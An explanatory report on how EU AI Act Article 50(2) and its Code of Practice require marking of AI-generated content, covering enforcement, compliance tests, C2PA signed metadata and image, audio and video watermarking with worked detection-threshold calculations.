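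These are maximum amounts. The European Commission expects authorities to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how far the provider cooperated. Member states may also provide for warnings and non-monetary measures. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines set a specific fine for an unmarked picture or a watermark that fails too often, so providers will learn the usual level of fines only from the first cases.

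### What signing the Code changes

A provider that signs the Code has the same duty under Article 50(2) as any other provider, but the European Commission says that authorities supervising signatories will focus on whether they have carried out the Code's measures. A signatory can opt out of a section of the Code, but it then loses the advantage of this approach for that section.

The Commission suggests that providers that haven't signed the Code do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their systems. This makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A provider that uses only one layer of marking can still argue that it complies, but it will probably have to explain why it left out the second layer that signatories use.

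When setting a fine, authorities may also treat commitments that a signatory has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. Signing alone doesn't count, and the authorities don't have to reduce the fine.

Signing the Code gives a company less certain legal protection than the Guidelines suggest. In the Guidelines, the Commission calls adherence a "legally certain way of demonstrating compliance". But in recital 41 of the Omnibus, the EU's lawmakers write that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require an authority to accept that a company following the Code complies with the Act, unless the authority could prove otherwise. Because there is none, a court could find that a signatory carried out every measure and still broke Article 50(2). The lawmakers used this limited effect to justify a simpler procedure,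 in which the Commission assesses a code but no longer approves it through a binding act.

In practice, an authority would find it awkward to punish a company for following a code that the Commission has declared adequate. Following the code therefore does protect a company, but that protection comes from the authorities' statements about how they will act.

### The position in December 2026

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's list had national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Three of these, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still waiting for a final national decision in April. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and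 a notifying authority (which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems). Another 12 had partly done so, and six had designated neither.

Enforcement arrangements looked more complete on 1 September. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Bulgaria was the only member state whose arrangements he still classed as undefined. Part of the improvement is because he searched national laws and decrees and included authorities that the Commission's lists didn't yet show. About two thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms.

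To enforce Article 50(2), a designated authority also needs national rules on penalties and staff who can test a watermark, and the counts don't measure either. Gaps in national enforcement matter most for smaller providers that build on other companies' models, since the AI Office supervises the large chatbots whatever the member states do.

The AI Office also has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff. Marking is one of many subjects the Office has to cover. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but sets no figure.

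Early enforcement has concentrated on other parts of the Act. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, the first enforcement actions under the powers that took effect in August. The requests concerned safety, security and copyright. Fines for missing marks would be surprising this early, because providers of older systems have had to comply only since 2 December and the AI Office must give a company its preliminary findings before fining it.

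The formal status of the Guidelines is slightly unclear. Formal adoption was to wait for all 24 language versions, but the European Commission's page of 5 November still lacks the Romanian one and gives no separate adoption date. This matters little to providers, because the Guidelines aren't binding either way and the authorities already know how the Commission interprets Article 50.

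## What must a provider do to comply?

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The Guidelines define these words only in general terms, while the Code describes how signatories should meet and test the requirements.

### The four requirements

For Bontcheva and colleagues, effectiveness requires that a detector find the mark and that the person checking a picture be able to obtain and understand the result. They set no metric for this and instead ask for an assessment with users, for which a signatory may run a panel study. A detector that finds every watermark but displays only "score 0.83" fails, because most people can't tell what the number means.

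Reliability is the detector's accuracy on unaltered content. A signatory first measures how often its detector is right, then how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. The test samples must include unmarked material, and as far as possible the signatory should not have used them to develop the system. For example, a watermark is unreliable if the detector finds it in nearly all of a generator's photorealistic scenes but only half of its flat, two-colour logos. A detector is also unreliable if it reports marks in ordinary photographs that have none.

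Robustness means that detection stays accurate after the content is altered. The Code lists everyday changes a solution has to withstand, such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing a picture and scanning it again. A watermark that disappears when a messaging app compresses the picture fails this requirement. Detection must also work if someone blurs the faces in a picture before checking it.

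Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks. Some attackers remove a mark, while others copy one from an AI picture onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. A watermark that anyone can transfer this way isn't robust, even if it survives cropping.

A provider fails the interoperability requirement if only its own app can find its watermark and it doesn't tell others how to connect to the detector. The Code phases in this requirement because established standards exist only for signed metadata. Signatories had to adopt those standards from the start and publish instructions for using their other detectors. By 2 February 2027, they must also link their watermark detection with other providers' systems, for example through a shared detector.

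Signatories assess all their techniques together, so a picture that loses its metadata in a screenshot can still pass if its watermark survives. The four requirements can conflict. For example, lowering the detection threshold to catch damaged watermarks causes more false alarms. The Code calls for the best possible balance among the requirements without ranking them.

### Feasibility, the state of the art and cost

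Under the Guidelines, technical feasibility depends on the system's architecture and operating environment. A firm's resources don't affect it. It may be impossible to keep a signing key secret in a generator that runs entirely on users' laptops, and the Code makes an exception for such cases.

The European Commission took its definition of the state of the art from its request for technical standards on high-risk AI. The definition is tied to accepted good practice, so a provider must update its watermark as that practice changes.

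Article 50(2) takes cost into account, but the Commission expects the cost of a measure to be disproportionate only in certain cases, such as sealed products and internal industrial output. It weighs that cost against how much the measure helps people recognise AI content, so a start-up can't argue simply that a watermark exceeds its budget. The Code makes compliance simpler for small firms, but mainly through lighter documentation and staff training rather than weaker marks.

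### Why most content needs two marks

The Guidelines allow a provider to use one marking technique or several, as long as the result meets the four requirements. But the Code requires its signatories to use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio, video and containerised text (text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document). It does so because Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for such content.

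Each layer makes up for a weakness of the other. Signed metadata mainly improves reliability and interoperability, because its signature is either valid or not and the metadata follows open standards. A watermark adds robustness, but its detector usually works only for one provider's technique.

Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. For example, a long cover letter that a chatbot writes in its chat window needs only a watermark, but if the user exports it from the chatbot as a Word document, the signatory must add signed metadata too.

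Web pages are harder to classify because the Code's glossary treats HTML files, for example, as containerised text but text shown on a website as free-form text, even though websites consist largely of HTML. The most practical reading is to classify the text by what the AI system delivers. A tool that exports a finished HTML article would then need both layers, while a chatbot wouldn't need to add metadata just because someone pastes its answer into a web page.

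Metadata alone is enough for some closed products. The AI system must be built into a physical product, its output must be mainly instructive, and technical measures must keep that output inside the product. A coffee machine that generates illustrated cleaning instructions on its own display could qualify, but not if it lets users send the pictures to their phones. The Code mentions "being captured" as one way for output to leave the product. This probably refers to built-in capture functions, because a literal reading would exclude every product with a screen that someone could photograph, including the Commission's own example of a car's navigation system.

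A single technique could eventually replace the two layers. The signatory would have to use recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks to prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well on all four requirements. Until these methods and benchmarks exist, the Code accepts documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. The Code gives no score for the two-layer solution, so the signatory would probably have to measure that solution first for comparison.

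### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can keep fingerprints and logs of its output, which can help when a mark is missing. If someone strips the watermark from a picture, its fingerprint may still match the provider's record, and the provider can use a log to identify a text too short to watermark.

Bontcheva and colleagues made both techniques optional because of their cost and the risks to privacy and security. A chatbot's log could contain letters to doctors or drafts of a resignation. Signatories that keep records must limit them to output, protect them and delete them when they are no longer needed. They must also let users control what is logged and for how long. This control protects privacy but makes the log less useful against deception, because a user who plans to mislead people could stop the system from keeping the evidence.

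The Code does not accept fingerprinting or logging alone. It gives no detailed reasons, but Article 50(2) requires output to be "marked", and an entry in the provider's database does not change the picture itself. Others also depend on the provider to search the database, and the record may disappear if the company closes. But recital 133 lists both techniques among the possible methods, so a court might not rule them out as firmly as the Code does.

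### Existing marks, tests and records

People often give AI systems content that already carries a mark. If a user uploads a picture with signed metadata and asks for a new background, a signatory must make its best efforts to keep the existing entry. It may update metadata that would otherwise become inaccurate. This duty covers only metadata in recognisable open formats, so an editing tool doesn't have to preserve another company's watermark.

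Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks, except for legitimate purposes such as security research. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools meant to defeat the marks. They aren't responsible under the Code for users who break the prohibition, but the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Code leaves open who is liable if someone strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads the picture.

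A signatory tests before launch and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. A company that builds on another firm's model can rely on that firm's tests. Outside experts and attack exercises are optional. If someone reports a substantiated problem, the signatory must correct it.

Signatories must also write down how they have carried out each measure and keep the document current. A high-level description is enough, and small firms can write a simpler one. If an authority makes a reasoned request, signatories must provide the document and give access to their marking and detection solutions.

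### An image generator from design to launch

Suppose a start-up in Lyon has signed the Code and plans to launch an image generator in March 2027. It uses another company's model, and customers can describe the picture they want or upload a photograph to edit.

The start-up first checks whether the model adds a watermark. According to Slaughter and May, the first draft of the Code would have required model makers who signed it to build in marking, but the final version only encourages this. This model doesn't add a watermark, so the start-up buys a tool that adds one to each finished picture. It also gets a signing certificate, keeps the private key on a secure server, and adds signed, time-stamped metadata recording that the picture was generated by AI. When a customer uploads a photograph that already has metadata, the software keeps that metadata.

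For testing, the start-up generates 10,000 pictures, including portraits, drawings and logos, and collects 10,000 unmarked pictures from cameras and other generators. Its detector might find the watermark in 99% of the unaltered marked pictures, 94% of screenshots, and 61% of pictures that staff have printed and scanned. Metadata doesn't help with the last two groups because screenshots and scans don't preserve it. The Code doesn't specify whether 61% is enough. The start-up has to decide whether a better tool is available and record why it chose this one.

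The detector reports no watermark in any of the 10,000 unmarked pictures, but its false-positive rate may still be above zero. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of samples gives a rough upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, here 0.03%. With that limit, checking a million unmarked pictures a month could produce up to about 300 false reports a month.

The start-up then tries to remove the watermark and to copy it onto a genuine photograph. It also asks people outside the company to read the detector's reports, and rewrites one that several of them misunderstand. At launch, it offers the detector for free and publishes instructions for connecting to it. The link to other providers' detection must also be ready by then, because the February deadline will have passed. When the start-up changes the model in the summer, it should repeat the tests.

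### If the start-up had not signed

The start-up would then have to justify its own measures, for example with the gap analysis that the European Commission suggests. It might look like this:

| Measure in the Code | What the start-up does instead | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata and a watermark | Uses only a watermark | How one layer meets all four requirements |
| Tests against common alterations | Relies on the tool maker's tests | Whether those tests cover its own kinds of pictures |
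| A link to other providers' detection | Has its own website for checking | How people find the right detector for an unknown picture |

The first row will probably be the hardest to justify, because the Code's drafters concluded that no single technique was yet good enough for images. It's less clear how closely the alternatives must match the Code. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content* reported that alternatives must offer an equivalent level of protection. The final Guidelines call only for "adequate" means, which gives providers somewhat more flexibility.

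### The dispute over the missing pass mark

The Code calls for "a high level of reliability" and low error rates but sets no figure for either. Until evaluators agree on common methods, signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry best practices. Two companies can therefore report that they detect 95% of marks even if one tested lightly compressed files and the other tested screenshots.

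Before the final Code appeared, Schmitt and colleagues argued that Article 50(2) gives providers no way to tell whether a particular watermark complies. They also asked who decides what is feasible, by what standard and when. The Code partly addresses these questions by listing the alterations to test and letting authorities review the results, but it sets no minimum standard for those results. Schmitt and colleagues also see a conflict between reliability and AI models that give different answers to the same question. This objection is weaker, because the Guidelines define reliability as the accuracy of the marking and detection solution, which a provider can measure even when the answers vary.

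Publishing more test results wouldn't be enough to let people compare providers. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that existing benchmarks for text watermarks use different metrics, text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates. The same watermark could therefore pass one benchmark and fail another. There is also no accredited body to audit the results.

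*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) calls for error rates by language and demographic group, and for tests with the compression formats and platforms that people use around the world. The Code requires tests on diverse content but doesn't explicitly require separate results for each language, so a provider could report a good average even if its watermark worked poorly in Finnish.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that would make such claims easier to check. Before launch, the provider would state which versions, languages, text lengths and alterations it had tested, with error rates for each and a list of cases where the solution fails. Each later check of a text would give one of three results: the evidence supports the presence of the watermark, doesn't support it, or is inconclusive.

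Their simulation of a simple text watermark shows why a certificate needs this much detail. They compared two sets of texts of the same length, with 15% of the tokens replaced in both. The detector's result was inconclusive for 5% of the texts in one set and 52% in the other. The texts in the second set were more predictable, which left less room for a watermark. A certificate that gave only the length and the amount of editing would not have shown this difference.

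The simulation also showed how a provider could easily overestimate a watermark's robustness. In this watermark, the signal at each token depends on that token and the four before it, so if an editor randomly replaces 10% of the tokens, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the signals survive. The detector can't separate the surviving signals from the damaged ones, which dilute its score. For texts of about 4,000 tokens, a provider who assumed that the detector could use the surviving signals at full strength would certify that the watermark tolerates the replacement of 36% of the tokens, when the real limit was 20%. An independent assessor could discover the error by running a test.

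Delbianco and colleagues used only artificial text and random replacements, so their figures don't describe any real product. An authority could learn from their certificate what a provider had measured, but the certificate would have no legal force, and the authority would still have to decide which error rates were acceptable.

The main argument against fixed thresholds is that they would soon be outdated. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote the Code to be as future-proof as possible because marking technology is changing quickly. A required detection rate could be too strict for short texts and too lenient for images, and providers might stop improving once they reached it.

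This is a good reason to keep such figures out of the AI Act, which is slow to amend. It is a weaker reason to keep them out of the Code, which the AI Office will review at least every two years. The Code already sets a technical threshold of 200 tokens for text, which its drafters expect to fall as methods improve. Even without fixing a pass mark, authorities could agree on a common test with a set of pictures, a list of alterations and a false-positive rate. The best providers' results would then give them a measurable basis for judging the state of the art.

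### The state of standards

Technical standards could eventually provide such tests. A harmonised standard turns the requirements of an EU law into technical specifications. The Commission requests it from one or more of the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and reviews the result. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that if it then cites the standard in the Official Journal, manufacturers that follow it automatically count as compliant. Signing the Code doesn't give providers that automatic status.

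Standards bodies are working on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's drafters say that European and international bodies still have work to do on marking. Metadata standards need to carry richer information, and watermarks need standards for the techniques and for the interfaces through which detectors communicate.

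Schmitt and colleagues found that the international standards on managing AI within an organisation (ISO/IEC 42001), AI trustworthiness (ISO/IEC 24028) and AI bias (ISO/IEC 24027) do not specify how to design, embed or verify a mark on AI output. They also found that C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata, gives too little support for texts that closely mix human and AI passages.

The European Commission lets providers use their own watermark detectors until suitable standards emerge. In the meantime, the AI Office can endorse common tests after consulting the AI Board and the Code's task force, which is optional for signatories. Until the Office endorses a test, each authority has to judge providers' internal benchmarks itself, so one country's authority may accept a watermark that another's rejects.

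## How does signed metadata show that a file came from AI?

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that started in 2021. The group calls the signed record in a file a Content Credential. A camera can use the standard to record that it took a photograph, and an image generator can use it to record that a picture is synthetic. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard.

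### How a generator writes the record

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, lays down how software builds the record. For a JPEG from the Lyon start-up's generator, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The software writes statements about the picture. One of them records its creation and has a field named digitalSourceType. For fully AI-generated media the value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a term from the vocabulary of IPTC, a standards body for the news media. A photograph with AI-generated parts gets a different value.
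2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it as a further statement. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one byte of the input changes.
3. It computes a hash of each statement and lists these hashes in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the start-up's private key and adds the start-up's certificate, which contains the matching public key.
5. It embeds the whole record in the JPEG.

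The signature covers only the claim, but the claim contains the hash of every statement, and one of those statements contains the hash of the picture. A change to the picture or to any statement therefore shows up as a mismatch.

The last step is circular, because the record sits inside the file whose hash it contains. To avoid this, the software reserves space for the record, hashes the rest of the file, and then fills in the space. Nobody can detect changes to the excluded bytes from the hash alone, so C2PA advises using a single excluded range where possible.

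A provider also has to put the AI statement in the claim's list of statements that the signer vouches for. The claim has a second list for statements that come from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed in. Since version 2.3, software may put entries about how it made a picture in either list. A record with the AI statement in the second list would therefore be valid, but the provider wouldn't be vouching that the picture came from AI.

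### How software checks the record

Software called a validator checks the record. It recomputes the hashes, compares them with the stored ones, and verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks who issued the certificate. C2PA maintains a list of trusted issuers, much as a web browser has a list of organisations that may vouch for websites. Validators must include this list and may add others, and a user can also choose to trust a particular signer.

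The trust list is necessary because anyone can create a certificate and sign a file with it. C2PA therefore calls a record valid if it is intact and correctly signed, and trusted only if its certificate also traces back to an issuer on a trust list. A record signed with a hobbyist's home-made certificate can be valid, but a validator will report the signer as untrusted.

### One picture, cropped in different programs

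Suppose the start-up's generator makes a picture of a flooded street, and someone crops it in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program validates the original, saves the validation result, and copies the generator's record into the new file. It also adds its own record that it opened and cropped the picture. This new record contains a hash of the cropped picture and a signature made with the program maker's key.

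A validator can check the editing program's record in full. It can check the signature on the generator's record, but not the hash of the original picture, because the original is no longer there. It has to rely on the editing program's note that everything matched when the program opened the file to link the two pictures.

An editing program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the record, or it may copy the old record unchanged into the new file.

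| File | Result of the check | What a person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original JPEG | Hash and signature match, signer trusted | The start-up's generator made the picture |
| Cropped in a program that supports C2PA | New hash and signature match, signer trusted | The picture came from the generator, and the editor cropped it |
| Cropped in a program that drops the record | No record found | Nothing about the origin |
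| Cropped in a program that copies the old record | Signature matches, picture hash doesn't | The picture has changed, or the record belongs to another file |

In the last case, the AI statement and its signature are still intact in the file. But under C2PA's rules, software should either hide information from a file that fails the check or display it with warnings, so someone who checks the cropped picture may never see that it came from AI. This caution makes less sense for AI marks than for photographs, where a forger could copy a camera's record onto a fake. A false AI mark could discredit a genuine photograph, but ordinary cropping is surely the more common reason for a mismatch.

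If someone opens the cropped file in a program that supports the standard and saves it again, the program produces a new valid record. C2PA notes in its explainer that the new signer then implicitly vouches for the earlier crop too.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid record from a trusted signer proves that the holder of a particular key signed its statements and that nobody has since changed them or the content they cover. The holder is normally the company behind the software or device, not the person using it. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes an optional extension that lets a named person or organisation add their own signature.

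The signature doesn't prove that the statements are true. C2PA (2025) says that its records show only whether the information is well formed and free from tampering. Even true statements can mislead. If someone uses a camera that supports C2PA to photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor, the camera correctly records that it took a photograph.

A valid record can also be incomplete. Software may redact some statements from earlier records, such as the location of a person who filmed police violence. It must not redact the entries about how a program made or edited the picture, which include the AI statement, and a validator rejects a file if someone has tried to. However, the specification only recommends keeping earlier records in the file, so an editing program that leaves out the generator's entire record, or never received it, can still sign a valid new one.

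### Expired certificates and stolen keys

A signed record can stop validating when the signer's certificate expires. Suppose the start-up's certificate runs until March 2028 and a newsroom checks the picture in 2029. Without a time-stamp, the validator compares the certificate with the current date and rejects the record. To prevent this, the generator can send a hash of its signature, but not the picture, to a time-stamping authority, which signs a confirmation that the signature existed at that moment. The validator then checks the certificate against the confirmed date, so the record stays valid after the certificate expires. C2PA encourages time-stamps but doesn't require them.

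Whoever steals a provider's private key can sign any statement in the provider's name, including that an AI-generated picture came from a camera. The issuer can then revoke the certificate. Time-stamps allow signatures from before the revocation date to remain valid, including any forgeries the thief made before then. A validator may skip the online check for revoked certificates, partly because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. If it skips the check and the file contains no information about the revocation, a forged record can pass.

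The risk is realistic enough that *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) includes it in its threat model. The highest of the model's five levels is an attacker who compromises a C2PA signing key on a budget below $50,000.

The signature algorithms will also have to change, because sufficiently powerful quantum computers could forge signatures made with the current ones. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist such attacks, once common software libraries support it reliably.

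### Generators on a user's own device

A provider that runs its generator on its own servers can keep the signing key there. If a generator that runs on a laptop contains the key, a skilled user can extract it, and revoking the key afterwards affects every honest user of the program. The Code makes an exception for such systems because of this difficulty.

The program could instead compute the hashes on the laptop and ask the provider's server to sign the claim. The picture would stay on the laptop, but the generator would need an internet connection and the provider would learn when someone used it. The server also couldn't check whether the hashes came from a generated picture or a photograph. Phones and cameras can each store their own key in protected hardware, so a stolen key would affect only one device.

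An offline device can sign a picture but can't obtain a time-stamp. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, other software can add one later. A time-stamp added later proves only that the record existed by then.

### Privacy

The record doesn't have to identify the user. C2PA leaves personal identity out of its core standard, and a generator can label a picture as synthetic without including the prompt or the user's name. This fits the Commission's instruction that providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark it.

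A camera's record may include where the owner took a photograph. If a customer uploads the photograph and asks for a new background, and the software preserves the record, everyone who receives the edited file will also receive the location. The Code requires signatories to make their best efforts to preserve such records, so a careful provider would offer to redact the location and keep the rest.

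### How files lose their metadata, and how a watermark can recover it

Screenshots lose signed metadata, and Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva point out that re-encoding by a social platform or deliberate removal also separates it from the content. Converting the file to another format can also lose the record, because some older formats, such as BMP, have no place for it. Even where the new format has one, the conversion changes the bytes, so the file no longer matches its recorded hash unless the converting program writes a new record.

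C2PA's remedy is for the provider to store a copy of the record in an online repository and embed an identifier in the picture as a watermark. When someone checks a screenshot, the software reads the identifier from the watermark and retrieves the record. C2PA calls records that software can recover in this way durable Content Credentials. Software can instead find the record using a fingerprint of the picture, which requires no embedded identifier.

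A recovered record is weaker evidence than an embedded one. Its hash belongs to the original file and won't match a screenshot, and C2PA forbids using a watermark in place of the hash. If someone takes a screenshot of the flooded street and paints in a burning house, the watermark, if it survives, leads to the record of the picture without the fire. A person can compare the two if the record includes a thumbnail of the original, but the software can't confirm that the copy is unchanged.

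Recovery also works only if the watermark survives, the checking software can read it, and the repository is still online. If each picture has its own identifier, whoever runs the repository may be able to see which pictures people are checking.

Recovery is useful but not essential for Article 50(2), because a watermark can already identify a picture as AI-generated. The recovered record adds who signed it, when, and what happened to the picture before then.

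### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

A screenshot can be expected to keep a picture's watermark but lose its metadata. If a picture has metadata but no watermark is found, the detector may have missed the watermark. The two marks contradict each other if valid signed metadata presents the picture as a person's work while the watermark identifies it as AI-generated.

A file can carry a validly signed record that omits its AI origin, even when no one has forged anything. For example, someone takes a screenshot of an AI-generated picture and pastes it into a design program, which signs a new record with no information about where the picture came from. The signature is valid, and the watermark is still in the picture. A dishonest user can do the same on purpose without stealing a key.

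Validators aren't built to detect a watermark that contradicts the signed metadata. C2PA's status codes for validation results include one for a missing watermark reference where an entry requires it, but none for this contradiction. If a newsroom checks metadata and watermarks with separate tools, each can return a clean result even when the two conflict.

Combining the results into one score doesn't necessarily help. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose the formula

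score = 1 − (1 − w₁s₁)(1 − w₂s₂)(1 − w₃s₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the results, from 0 to 1, of checking the metadata, the watermark and a cryptographic proof of which model made the file. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each check counts. If the first two weights are 0.8, both checks succeed fully, and there is no proof about the model, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, compared with 0.8 for one successful check. The formula doesn't compare what the metadata and the watermark indicate about the file's origin, so contradictory signals can score as highly as signals that agree.

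When a detector finds an AI watermark but the signed metadata doesn't mention AI, the source of the valid record helps explain the conflict. If a camera's original record still matches the picture, nobody can have added the watermark afterwards, because that would have changed the hash. Most likely, either the detector raised a false alarm or the camera photographed a marked picture. If the valid record comes from an editing program and contains no earlier history, the watermark deserves more weight, because an AI statement is easy to leave out.

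Providers can make some contradictions easier to spot by recording in the metadata that they have added a watermark. If a validator then finds no watermark, that is a reason to examine the file more closely.

### PDFs, office files and plain text

C2PA can also attach records to files that the Code calls containerised text. PDF software often saves changes by appending them to the end of the file. C2PA lets each appended section have its own set of records, so a PDF can contain one set from the chatbot that wrote a report and another from the program someone used to revise it. Support for Word documents, e-books and similar formats came with version 1.4 in November 2023, as Rosenthol announced.

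Signed metadata is much harder to attach to plain text. The Code treats plain text as unable to carry metadata, but version 2.3 of the standard introduced a way to hide the record in the text itself. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* explains how this works. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. They normally adjust the look of the character before them and are otherwise invisible. The software turns the record into a string of these selectors and adds it to the end of the text.

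The hidden string can be longer than the text. A 300-word cover letter has fewer than 2,000 visible characters, but a 10,000-byte record adds 10,000 invisible ones, which take up about 39 kilobytes in the usual encoding. Encypher, which helped write the standard and sells related services, states that the characters survive copying and pasting, but this is true only if the user copies the end of the text and the receiving app doesn't remove invisible characters. Changing a comma breaks the hash, and retyping the letter removes the record. The method suits a finished press release better than a chatbot's answer that the user will edit, so it doesn't replace a text watermark.

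Version 2.4 describes two more methods for text. Software can put the record, or a link to it, in a comment within the file, which works for source code and some other structured formats. On a web page, software can put the record or link in the part of the HTML that browsers don't display, but copying a paragraph from the page doesn't copy the record.

### Progress at ISO

C2PA stores its records in a container format that is an international standard, ISO 19566-5. The C2PA specification is itself becoming an international standard, ISO 22144, which Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva still described as a draft in July 2026. Publication by ISO would make the specification easier to cite in contracts and technical rules, but would not by itself make it a harmonised standard under EU law.

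## How are watermarks put into images, audio and video, and do they last?

A screenshot of the start-up's flooded-street image carries no signed metadata, so only a watermark in the pixels can mark it as AI-generated. A provider can add the watermark after the image is finished (what Bontcheva and colleagues call post-hoc watermarking) or while the model generates it (model watermarking). The Code accepts both methods, but the watermarks they produce survive different kinds of alteration.

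### Marking finished content

Google's SynthID for images adds its watermark to finished pictures. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that changes the pixels slightly and a decoder that looks for the change. By October 2025, Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames.

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, a paper from Meta, explain how developers usually train such a pair:

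1. The encoder receives a picture and a message, which is a string of bits, and produces a faint pattern. The software adds the pattern to the picture.
2. The software alters the marked picture at random, for example by cropping, rotating, brightening or compressing it.
3. The decoder tries to read the message from the altered picture.
4. The software adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer errors and the pattern becomes harder to see.

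The two goals in the last step conflict, because a stronger pattern is easier to read but also easier to see. Pixel Seal first learns a strong, visible pattern and then fades it, while a third network learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The software also weakens the pattern in smooth areas such as sky, where people notice changes most easily.

Meta's AudioSeal applies the same idea to sound. A digital recording consists of thousands of measurements per second, called samples. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) explains that AudioSeal marks every sample and that its detector gives each one a probability of being marked. The recording's score is the share of samples with a probability above 0.5.

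Developers can watermark a video by marking its individual frames. Some earlier systems used large networks that process several frames together, but Souček and colleagues adapt their image model to video without retraining it.

The main advantage of marking finished content is that the encoder works with any generator. Google, for example, can replace its image model and keep the same watermark. But because marking is a separate step, anyone who runs the software on their own computer can skip it.

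### Marking during generation

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to put the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of the picture, which the last part of the network turns into pixels. The method retrains only this last part, so that every picture it produces contains the same 48-bit message and there is no separate marking step to leave out. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images.

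Another method, Gaussian Shading, hides the message in the model's starting noise. A diffusion model begins with random numbers, normally drawn from a bell curve, and turns them into a picture step by step. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) explains that Gaussian Shading lets the message determine which part of the curve each number comes from. In the simplest case, a 0 selects a number from the lower half and a 1 selects a number from the upper half. If the message looks random, the noise as a whole still follows the bell curve, so the watermark should not make the pictures worse. To read the message, the detector runs the generation process backwards and estimates the starting noise.

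This reversal takes a lot of computing power. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check pictures far more often than providers generate them, which is one reason they chose to mark finished content. They add that marks made during generation tie the detector to a particular model and can reduce the variety of pictures the model produces. Image quality seems to be less of a problem. Abud and colleagues tested six such methods, with 5,000 images each, and found negligible differences between marked and unmarked output.

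### How many bits have to match

A decoder extracts a message from every picture, even one that has no watermark. If the provider always embeds the same 48 bits, the detector can count how many of the extracted bits match them. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match with a probability of one half, like a coin flip, so about 24 match by chance. The probability that at least 41 match is

[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000031

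Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose 41 of the 48 positions. The result is about 3 in 10 million.

The detector doesn't require all 48 bits because editing damages some of them. Suppose a picture has been compressed so heavily that the decoder reads each bit correctly with a probability of only 90%, independently of the others. The choice of threshold then matters a great deal:

| Matching bits required | Chance of flagging an unmarked picture | Share of damaged marked pictures found |
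|---|---|---|
| 34 | About 3 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 41 | About 3 in 10 million | 90% |
| 44 | About 8 in 10 billion | 47% |

A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures a day would get almost 3 million false alarms a day at the lowest threshold, about 300 at the middle one and about one at the highest. But at the highest threshold, it would miss more than half of the marked pictures that had been damaged.

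A detector also needs a stricter threshold when it checks for more possible messages. If it looks for any of 1,000 messages, for example one for each customer of a watermarking service, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances to match by chance. Fernandez and colleagues therefore raise the threshold from 41 to 44 to keep the false-positive rate below one in a million.

These calculations assume that the bits extracted from unmarked pictures behave like fair coins. Souček and colleagues see the resulting guarantee as an advantage, because a provider doesn't need to test thousands of unmarked pictures to set the threshold. Gowal and colleagues don't trust the assumption and set their threshold using real unmarked pictures. Both approaches can fail, as Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*

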